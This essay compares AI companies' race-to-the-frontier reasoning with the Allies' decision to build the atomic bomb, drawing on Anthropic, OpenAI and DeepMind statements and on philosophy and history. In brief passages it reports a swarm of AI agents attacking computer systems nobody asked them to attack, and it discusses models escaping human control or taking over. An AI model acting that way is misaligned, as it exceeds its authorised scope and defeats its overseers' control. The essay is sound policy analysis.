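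By the summer of 2026, Altman was asking for much the same oversight as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. All three also favoured a body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous, and they wanted the United States to set the terms. They had recently seen the alternative, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. OpenAI, hoping to escape the same treatment, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Altman had already offered in 2015 to support regulation aggressively, but the group he wanted in charge was now the United States, which included Google.

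### Anthropic: three reasons for being at the frontier

The founders of Anthropic had helped cause the rapid AI progress that worried them. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that several founders developed scaling laws in 2019, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data. The same team led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), arguably the first modern large language model.

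Anthropic gave its reasoning most briefly in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document about the values and character it wants its models to have. It describes its position as peculiar because it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with the frontier left to others. Altman made the same argument in his email, but for a developer "other than Google" rather than a safety-focused one. Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

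The constitution's argument does not settle what a careful company can achieve once it is at the frontier. Anthropic has given three answers, each requiring something different of the company.

One reason is that safety research needs frontier models. In *Core views*, Anthropic called this "a major reason" for its existence. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers by written principles. Researchers also have to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

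This reason involves no enemy and does not require Anthropic to be first. The company feared that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", so a laboratory fairly near the front would be enough. This reason has no wartime equivalent, since nobody proposed building an atomic bomb to learn how to make atomic bombs safe.

Anthropic acknowledged that research on frontier models can hasten the arrival of dangerous ones. It said that it generally did not publish work on capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. But according to the LessWrong review, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If Mallaby's account is right,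 Anthropic's restraint did not prevent acceleration, because a competitor that knew of the model had to guess when it would come out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment risks would have been like doing "experiments on bacteria" to learn about human psychology. He wrote that current models, by contrast, offer a wealth of insight. This supports the claim that safety researchers need strong models. But it also implies that much of what a safety company could learn at the frontier in 2023 was of limited use, and that the best reason to be there was to keep a place for later. *Core views* is consistent with this, because Anthropic already expected the worst problems to appear late.

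Another answer is that a careful company can lead its rivals to improve, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes several ways this works. Competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei gives the most detail on recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

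Amodei adds that by a race to the top he does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one, which rejects the plainest version of "better us first". The aim is for other companies to copy Anthropic's good behaviour, whether or not Anthropic beats them. The physicists at Los Alamos had no such hope of raising safety standards in the German project. Even so, the reasoning gives Anthropic a motive to lead. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others, although a company that is not leading still has some, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His account of how much Anthropic influences other companies needs outside evidence, because he is its chief executive.

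The last reason is that autocracies might otherwise build AI first. In September Amodei wrote that declining to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he wrote more bluntly that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as one of his reasons for thinking that stopping or pausing AI development is undesirable as well as infeasible.

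This reason is the most like the one the Allies had in 1941, because it is directed against a type of enemy and the aim is to get there first. But it applies to democracies as a group, and Anthropic is only one of the American companies at the frontier. If Anthropic closed, the United States would still have OpenAI and Google. So fear of an authoritarian AGI justifies somebody in a democracy building it, but it justifies Anthropic in particular only if the company adds to the lead or is more careful than the American companies that would otherwise do the work. To justify Anthropic on the second ground, Amodei needs the "race to the top" argument or something like it.

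The reasons also conflict in practice. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason to go fast, while safety research takes time, and Amodei wrote in September that building too fast is "reckless". He described Anthropic's course since its founding as a "middle way" between recklessness and leaving the technology to others. He changed his mind about speed in 2026 because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He now wants democracies to slow their companies down together, while using export controls to stay ahead of China.

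Amodei is also motivated by the good that AI could do, which had little place in the wartime memoranda. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who take such estimates seriously will think that more people will die if AI is delayed. Hassabis has the same hope and gives it as the reason for his life's work. This makes the two men harder to compare with the scientists who urged the Allies to build a bomb, because Amodei and Hassabis would have a reason to go on even if every rival disappeared.

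### Whether the risk depends on the builder

For years people have asked Amodei whether the benefits of AI are worth the danger. He thinks this question treats AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster whoever builds it. In his view the chance depends on what the builders and their governments do. Whether a criminal can use a model to design a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how well the company has tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how it was trained, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore considers how to build AI as important a question as whether to build it.

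On this point, the difference between AI and the bomb supports the companies' argument. The wartime scientists could influence who had the bomb first and could try to influence its use, but careful work at Los Alamos did not reduce the harm to the people of Hiroshima. If Amodei is right, a careful builder makes safer AI, so who builds it matters more than who built the bomb.

But his reply depends on careful building working well enough. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that care is enough. In September he acknowledged that incidents similar to the one with OpenAI's agents, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Care may have made these incidents less severe, but it had not yet kept such agents within bounds.

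Safeguards on Claude do nothing about models built by other developers, so Amodei's reply has to rely on the race to the top or on regulation to make those models safer. He adds that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly made or malicious ones. Frisch and Peierls had seen no answer to a German bomb except a counter-threat, but Amodei expects AI to defend against attacks as well as deter them. If it does, having good systems in time would matter more than having them first, and matching a rival would give much of the protection that the wartime planners thought they could get only by being first.

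### Who brings up the bomb

Hassabis and Altman have themselves compared their work to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had expected to have to raise the subject tactfully, but "they bring it up for you". Altman volunteered that he shared a birthday with Oppenheimer. Hassabis told Mallaby that DeepMind's first London office was near the pedestrian crossing where Szilard had the idea of the nuclear chain reaction, and that the place was perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project". Mallaby was retelling these conversations, so the wording may be his. Altman's 2015 email is firmer evidence because he wrote the phrase "Manhattan Project" himself.

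The two men took from the history the idea of gathering exceptional people around one enormous goal. Neither was casting a competitor as Nazi Germany, but each wanted a Manhattan Project of his own, which put them in a race. Anthropic's *Core views* instead likened the possible impact of AI to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and compared the cost of training models to that of the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Unlike the founders, the US Energy Department and its secretary were talking about a country winning when they called AI the next Manhattan Project.

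The table sets the companies' reasons beside those of the scientists who first urged the Allies to build a bomb.

| | Whom they feared | What being early was for | What would make them the better builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime scientists, 1939–41 | Nazi Germany | At first to match a German bomb, soon to have one before Germany did | They were working against Hitler, and few thought it needed further argument |
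| DeepMind | At first a race between laboratories; later, threats to democratic values and misuse of widely available models | To be the only project, with time to work carefully | Scientific caution, and a pledge against military use that Google has abandoned |
| OpenAI | Google, then anyone who might control AGI alone | To share the technology widely; from 2018, to have influence over its effects | Non-profit control and a duty to humanity |
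| Anthropic | Less careful developers, and authoritarian states | To study frontier models, improve rivals' conduct and keep democracies ahead | Priority for safety research, and openness about risks |

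## The argument set out premise by premise

Conant made the "better us first" argument in one sentence and Altman in two, so both left most of its steps unstated. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, has described its general form. Someone chooses to do something that would be bad because of its effects on other people. They do it because it improves their chance of winning a race, and they believe the world will be better off if they win than if a competitor does. By this definition, people can be racing even if they think nobody else will speed up in response.

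Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A rival is trying to build the technology and may succeed.
2. Somebody will build it whether or not we join.
3. We would handle it better than the others.
4. Being first would let us use that advantage.
5. Our joining does not add more danger than it removes.
6. We will stop if the reason for building lapses.

The last premise is about continuing the work. Without it, the other premises can justify starting work on a dangerous technology but not finishing it after circumstances have changed.

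### Which premises each case needed

Frisch and Peierls needed few of these premises, because they wanted only to match a possible German bomb, and that possibility was reason enough for them to start. Compton and Conant wanted to get the bomb first, so they also needed to show that being first would help.

The British also didn't need to claim that they would be better owners of the bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes two arguments for racing. The self-interested argument works if losing would be a disaster for the nation. The moral argument requires that the world be much better off if the nation wins. A government that feared a German bomb could rely on self-interest alone, though the moral argument was also easy to make with Hitler as the rival.

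The 1940 case did depend on the premise that joining the race would add no more danger than it removed, but Frisch and Peierls said little about what would happen to an unneeded bomb. The MAUD Committee came close to denying the premise about stopping when it argued that the work would be worth finishing even if the war ended first.

The AI companies' argument needs more of the listed premises than the Manhattan Project's did. A company cannot plead self-defence, so its argument depends largely on the claim that it is the better builder. Of Anthropic's three reasons, only keeping democracies ahead of autocracies requires anyone to be first.

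Being first matters most if it brings what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They count this among the assumptions behind the case for racing. Aschenbrenner described a gentler use for a lead, in which the United States would devote part of it to extra safety work and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this would work in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough to disarm without intolerable losses. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

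### A worked example

The comparison below is a simple illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a newcomer is deciding whether to join the developers already at work, and let

- *r* be the chance of catastrophe if others build the technology first,
- *u* be the chance of catastrophe if the newcomer builds it first,
- *p* be the newcomer's chance of being first,
- *q* be the chance that somebody builds it if the newcomer stays out, and
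- *e* be the rise in everyone's risk caused by the newcomer's joining.

If the newcomer stays out, the risk of catastrophe is *qr*. If it joins, and somebody is then certain to build the technology, the risk is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *e*. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

*p*(*r* − *u*) > *e* + (1 − *q*)*r*

The left side is the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by how much safer it is than the others. The right side is the danger the newcomer adds by joining, plus the danger the world would have avoided if nobody had built the technology.

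Let *r* be 20%, *u* 12%, *p* 25%, *q* 1 and *e* zero. In this example, the newcomer is much more careful than its competitors, and they would certainly build the technology without it. Joining reduces the risk from 20% to 18%. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Risk if the newcomer stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% |
| Joining raises everyone's risk by 2 points (*e* = 2 points) | 20% | 20% |
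| There is a 10% chance that nobody else would build it (*q* = 0.9) | 18% | 18% |
| The newcomer has a one in ten chance of being first | 20% | 19.2% |
| The newcomer's own AI would be perfectly safe (*u* = 0) | 20% | 15% |
| Joining lowers everyone's risk by 3 points (*e* = −3 points) | 20% | 15% |

Either a small acceleration or a modest chance that the others would have failed is enough to cancel the gain. The last two rows show why Amodei puts so much weight on the race to the top. A newcomer that is unlikely to win can do only limited good through its own product, but if its example improves its competitors, *e* can be negative. In this illustration, making everyone's AI 3 points safer does as much good as making the newcomer's own AI flawless.

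The 20% is within the range that people discuss, though it is not an estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe in its model of two competing states. It reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on that scale, and that median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5%. The overall level of risk matters less to the decision than it may seem. If *r* and *u* were both half as large, the newcomer would still need to be more than 90% sure that others would build the technology without it, because that threshold depends only on *p* and the ratio of *u* to *r*.

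Saunders would require a much wider margin than the inequality does. Because the calculation may be wrong, he thinks benefits only slightly larger than the costs cannot justify imposing a serious risk on other people, but benefits ten times as large might. By that standard, a gain of 2 points would justify joining only if *e* were at most 0.2 points, and nobody can measure a company's effect on the world's safety that precisely.

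The inequality also leaves out the benefits of AI. If AI will cure diseases, a newcomer might accept a slightly higher risk to get the cures sooner. But if others would deliver the same cures later, the newcomer mainly adds speed, which is also one of the main ways it could raise everyone's risk.

Misuse by governments is missing too, unless *u* includes it. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a superintelligence able to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. A careful company could build a system that does exactly what its operators intend and then lose it to a government that uses it to end democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and making AI follow its designers' intentions removes only one, a takeover by AI with its own goals. It does not by itself prevent deliberate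 misuse, a preventive war, a gradual surrender of human control or the collapse of overstrained institutions.

### An enemy's weapon and an accident

The inequality assumes that the danger of the technology depends only on who builds it first. For an enemy's weapon this is too pessimistic, because a country that comes second can still deter the enemy. Suppose a late bomb would cut the danger of the enemy's bomb from 20% to 15%. With the other numbers unchanged, joining would reduce the risk from 20% to about 14%, compared with 18% in the original example. Most of the improvement comes from cases where the newcomer loses the race.

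Deterrence works on a government that is choosing whether to attack, but it does nothing about an AI system that has escaped its developers by mistake. If a careless company loses control of a superintelligence in March, a careful company does not undo the accident by finishing a safe one in April. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in an AI race: falling behind a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology itself. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. Roussel and colleagues call such a loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and its rival alike.

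A well-made AI could still help if the accident unfolded slowly, just as Amodei expects it to help against malicious systems. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

The bomb project did face one danger of this kind. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed both Americans and Germans no matter who built the bomb. Saunders notes that their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt before the first test.

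The risk of an accident makes second place less useful, which seems to strengthen the case for a careful company to be first. But the same risk also makes every additional competitor more dangerous, since any of them might cause the accident. Being first isn't enough, because a careless company can still have an accident later unless the leader can stop it. Building the atomic bomb first did not let the United States prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own in 1949.

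The stakes for the winner also differ. Katzke and Futerman point out that people want to win this race because they assume superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces. On the same assumption, a state that lost control of its superintelligence would be in mortal danger from it, whereas America's atomic bombs could not act against America on their own.

The distinction also divides the companies' reasons. One is the fear that an authoritarian state will use AI it controls as a weapon, and having comparable AI might be enough protection against that. A careless laboratory is feared mostly because it could cause an accident, and the remedy is to make the laboratory more careful or to stop it.

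### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Even if the inequality favours joining, some people would still refuse, because they think it matters who does the harm as well as how much harm there is. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this question in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). The main example in the authorised Polish version, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer could give the same excuse, yet Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

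Glover rejected the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", because an accurate description of what the scientist does has to mention the equally qualified person waiting to take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the results would be no worse than if they all refused. He also doubted that leaving a task to others was unfair when it made the task no harder for them. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, answers that people who care about fairness may think unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody.

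Glover thought side effects gave a better reply. If the scientist refused, he could do useful research instead, might influence colleagues, and could campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Years of work against his convictions might also damage his honesty and self-respect. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people abandon a currency, for instance, confidence falls and more people abandon it. A new AI laboratory can start such a spiral if its arrival persuades others to hurry. That harm is part of *e* in the inequality.

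A company may answer that it speeds up AI too little for anybody to notice. Glover also answered this kind of argument. In his example, a hundred armed bandits rob a hundred villagers, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, every bandit takes a single bean from each bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as they did the first week, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, however thinly it is spread. By this principle, a company cannot count its part in a general acceleration of AI as zero.

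Glover accepted the excuse where the side effects were too small to matter. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He thought people who followed it strictly were avoiding guilt themselves while letting others suffer. He was answering Bernard Williams, who had imagined a traveller, Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting the other one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that only counting lives missed what made the choice hard.

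Another of Williams's characters, George, is closer to an AI researcher worried about safety. George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them, and if he refuses, a much keener scientist will take the job. Williams thought George's commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill accepts the point about George but thinks it applies to few real careers. He thinks it can be right to take a job in a harmful industry if the worker does no more harm than a replacement would, does not intend the harm and uses the position to do good. He cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He does not extend the argument to jobs such as contract killing.

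MacAskill's reasoning applies well to a researcher who takes a job at an existing AI company, because somebody else would probably have filled it. It applies much less well to the founders of a new company. MacAskill distinguishes between filling a vacancy at a charity, which changes only who does the work, and donating money that pays for additional workers. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were each an additional laboratory, so their founders can use this reasoning only if the world would have had about as much AI development without them.

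*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which participants didn't use the excuse to justify a selfish choice when a social norm condemned that choice as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to choose selfishly if somebody else would otherwise have done so. This finding is about behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether the excuse is a good one. But it supports Glover's point about influence, because a scientist whose refusal helps establish a norm may also make the excuse less tempting to the next person offered the job.

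## Whether there is a rival to beat

The "better us first" argument starts from the premise that a rival is trying to build the technology and may succeed. The Allies believed this of Germany from 1939 until late 1944. Germany did have a uranium project, but it was smaller than they thought.

### The German project

Only a few dozen scientists in Germany worked on uranium during the first two years of the war, according to the historian Mark Walker. They studied ways of separating isotopes, experimented with model reactors and made modest progress. Nobody hurried them, because Germany seemed to be winning without new weapons. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, the army's weapons office, which ran the project, concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency.

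The scientists then had to find new backers or risk service at the front. Werner Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium were explosives of unimaginable effect. He did not promise a bomb in time to win the war, but he argued that Germany had to continue the research because the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave the research strong support but did not turn it into an industrial programme. According to Belfield, this was because Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, arms production needed the workers and raw materials, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

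Accounts differ on when Germany decided against building a wartime bomb. The army gave up on one in the winter of 1941–42, Belfield puts the leadership's decision in June 1942, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that the Germans had decided by the end of 1942. These dates are consistent if the army lost interest first and nobody later reversed its judgement. Walker finds that American and German results were comparable until the summer of 1942. After that the Americans built factories and a weapons laboratory, while the war made research in Germany difficult and at times impossible. By 1945 the Germans had come close to separating uranium isotopes and running a reactor, but had done neither.

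Some of the German scientists later claimed that they had not wanted to succeed. The British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, and recorded their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker describes how Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that the physicists had not built a bomb because, on principle, they did not want to. Otto Hahn did not believe him, and another detainee called the claim absurd. Heisenberg said, more practically, that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. If he was right, Germany stayed out of the race more from caution about resources than from conscience, and the Allies could not have counted on that caution.

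### What the Allies knew

The Allies learned very little about this at the time. Most of the Allied side of the table below comes from *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016), a student thesis, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a doctoral dissertation based on American archives.

| Year | What the Allies heard or believed | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Germany has stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines | The army starts a uranium project |
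| 1940 | An American officer passes on a story that German physicists are too busy with atomic work to take on other war research | A few dozen scientists work on isotopes and model reactors |
| 1941 | A German physicist sends word that many colleagues are working intensely on a uranium bomb | The army begins to doubt that a bomb can affect the war |
| 1942 | American scientists fear German bombs in 1943; Bush admits he has almost no real information | The army gives up the project; Speer funds research but no crash effort |
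| 1943 | Groves takes charge of atomic intelligence | Research continues on a small scale |
| 1944 | Captured papers show that Germany has no bomb and is not close to one | Experiments with reactors continue |
| 1945 | American teams seize the laboratories, the scientists and most of the uranium | The war ends before any German reactor works |

In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had taken no definite steps to find out. Later estimates relied mostly on the Americans' own progress. In June, Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they should be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Harold Urey assumed that the Germans were as efficient as his own colleagues and had a year's start, so he expected them to have a separation plant running by the summer of 1943.

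Evidence from Germany was much weaker. Szilard reported that the Germans might already have a chain reaction. A German physicist had told his son, who told a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, who told Szilard. Bush hoped to find German plants by looking for unusual demand for electricity, but gave up in September because Germany had ample power and a plant could draw on the existing grid. In December he told the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff that any estimate would be speculative, then guessed that Germany might be six months to a year ahead. Some scientists sent their families out of Chicago because they expected Hitler to drop radioactive material there on Christmas Day.

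Houghton attributes this alarm to American success. The Germans had looked less dangerous while a bomb was only a theory, but each result that made an American bomb more likely seemed to make a German one more likely too. The Americans could soundly infer from their results what physics allowed, but not what the German government had chosen to fund. On 17 June 1942, Roosevelt let Bush move from experiments to production. Belfield dates Germany's decision against a bomb to the same month.

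Britain may have had better information. By that summer, its spies had found that the heavy water Germany took from Norway was going only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which pointed to experiments rather than production. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the atomic age might not have followed if Britain had shared this with Washington. Paul Rosbaud, a scientific publisher's adviser who spied for Britain, is also said to have reported the German decision to give up on a bomb, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, describes the published evidence for this as thin.

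The Americans learned how far Germany had got with a bomb by sending an intelligence mission behind their advancing armies. Groves's mission, code-named Alsos, began in Italy in December 1943. Two Italian physicists thought a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), and in Paris in 1944 Joliot-Curie said that the Germans had made little progress. Clues in France and Holland led to the university at Strasbourg, where, according to HistoryNet, the Nazis had installed leading scientists and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. The mission reached the city in November 1944. The physicists there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers by candlelight, according to Big Think. He concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and would not do so any time soon.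 Groves stopped worrying altogether only in April 1945, when his men found about 1,100 tons of missing uranium ore in Germany.

Houghton counts the mission as a triumph of American intelligence. Scholars reviewing his later book are less impressed (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*). They point out that the Americans became sure only by invading, and Joshua Rovner adds that Groves and other officials repeatedly played down reports that Germany had no significant programme. Rovner finds this understandable, because a false alarm would do far less harm than missing a real Nazi bomb, but this false alarm helped bring nuclear weapons into existence.

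### Belfield and the missile gap

Belfield argues that there was no rival bomb to deter, because neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. He thinks that without the scientists' advocacy and labour, the United States would not have made its huge effort when it did, and nuclear weapons might have arrived at a better time for agreeing on controls.

His other main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. A month later a report to President Eisenhower warned that America was falling behind. The air force and the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61. An attack with that many missiles could have destroyed most American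 bombers on the ground, so the United States rushed to build its own.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. His colleagues worked through the night, and he and another young analyst did not join the generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. Then in 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in those three years and had chosen not to, which undermined the belief that they were bent on conquest as Hitler had been.

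The two cases support Belfield to different degrees. The Soviet Union was a real rival that had tested its missile before the Americans tested theirs, and its leader encouraged the Americans to overestimate it. Germany was also a real rival until the summer of 1942, if Walker is right that the two sides had reached similar results. "A race against nobody" describes the later years of the Manhattan Project well but the first three years badly. The mistake in both cases was to assume that a rival able to make an all-out effort was making one.

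Belfield also mentions cases where a rival was underestimated. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb no earlier than 1953, but it came in 1949. Belfield chose his main cases because they were mistaken races, so they show that such races happen and can do great harm, but they don't show how often a feared rival turns out to be imaginary.

Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right to act as they did on what they knew. If a sensible person with the evidence of 1941 would have built the bomb, then the lesson is more about information than judgement. Belfield advises anyone who wants a crash programme to be highly confident first that a rival has one. For Frisch and Peierls, a possible German bomb was reason enough to start. A government that follows Belfield's rule may start too late against a rival it cannot see, but under theirs it will sometimes build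 a terrible weapon when no rival is building one. Belfield therefore recommends spending heavily on finding out whether a rival has a programme. The American record gives his advice some support, as the project was well under way before anyone in Washington tried to learn what the Germans were doing.

Albert Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter to Roosevelt had been the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification. He had said earlier that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. These remarks are good evidence of how much the German threat mattered to him, but they are not good evidence that he was responsible for the bomb, because the letter seems to have done little to speed up the American work.

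### From Google to China

The AI companies have named three rivals, beginning with Google. OpenAI's founders had better grounds for fearing Google than the Allies had for fearing Germany, because the founders knew the people at DeepMind, and Musk had heard its plans from the inside. They could be wrong only about what Google would do with AGI.

Anthropic's founders worried about less careful developers, a description that could fit many companies. This rival is harder to rule out than a German bomb, because nothing like the Strasbourg papers could show that no such company exists. It is also easier to influence. Amodei told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, that Western companies can all be brought under the same law, whereas the United States and China face each other in "Hobbesian international anarchy".

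In that interview, Amodei made the case for treating China as the rival. He counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and now one in China. He argued that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for each to keep pushing, and neither could take time over safety. He wanted America to have a lead of perhaps two years, of which it might use six months to make its own systems safe, and he wanted export controls on chips to widen the gap. He expected the two states to "race to build it as fast as they can" unless somebody produced compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone. He said he had long thought that America should stay ahead but had not talked about it before.

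By September 2026, the supposed Chinese rival had become a reason for American AI companies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies avoid and could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

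### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's official plans focus more on the economy than on superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry and daily life. Neither sets a date for superintelligence. Chinese companies have been more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the goal. The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones.

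Statements from the Chinese state in late 2026 point towards caution. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side had put it in a written statement.

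None of this proves that China is holding back. A government can fear a technology and still hurry to build it, as the American companies do. But the essay and the summit weaken one part of Amodei's 2025 case. He understood at the time that Chinese officials had shown little interest in talking about AI safety, and he hoped this would change, which it has to some extent.

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's September essay as another sign that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers, one of whom objected that Amodei wanted cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another argued that once people describe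 AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The ministry and these researchers think the United States is racing China, but their statements do not show what China is building.

Bauschard, a sceptic, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that nobody has explained what a "lead in AI" means. China might have more robots in its factories while America has the better model, and a model that scores well on a test does not build drones, which need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, but assumes that in China the same systems will obey the state that owns them.

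This objection is partly fair. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. But Bauschard is right that the military danger depends on particular abilities, such as cyberattacks that the other side cannot stop, and a rival that is months behind on general tests may or may not have them. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed. There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence in order to dominate others.

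### A visible rival without a war

The comparison with Germany fails partly because no AI company is at war. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a government that was already conquering its neighbours and would have used the bomb, whereas OpenAI's first rival was DeepMind, a London laboratory whose co-founder Demis Hassabis also worried about safety. China is an adversary of the United States in many respects, but the two countries trade, negotiate and hold summits. Competing with either is a weaker reason to build something dangerous than fear of Hitler was.

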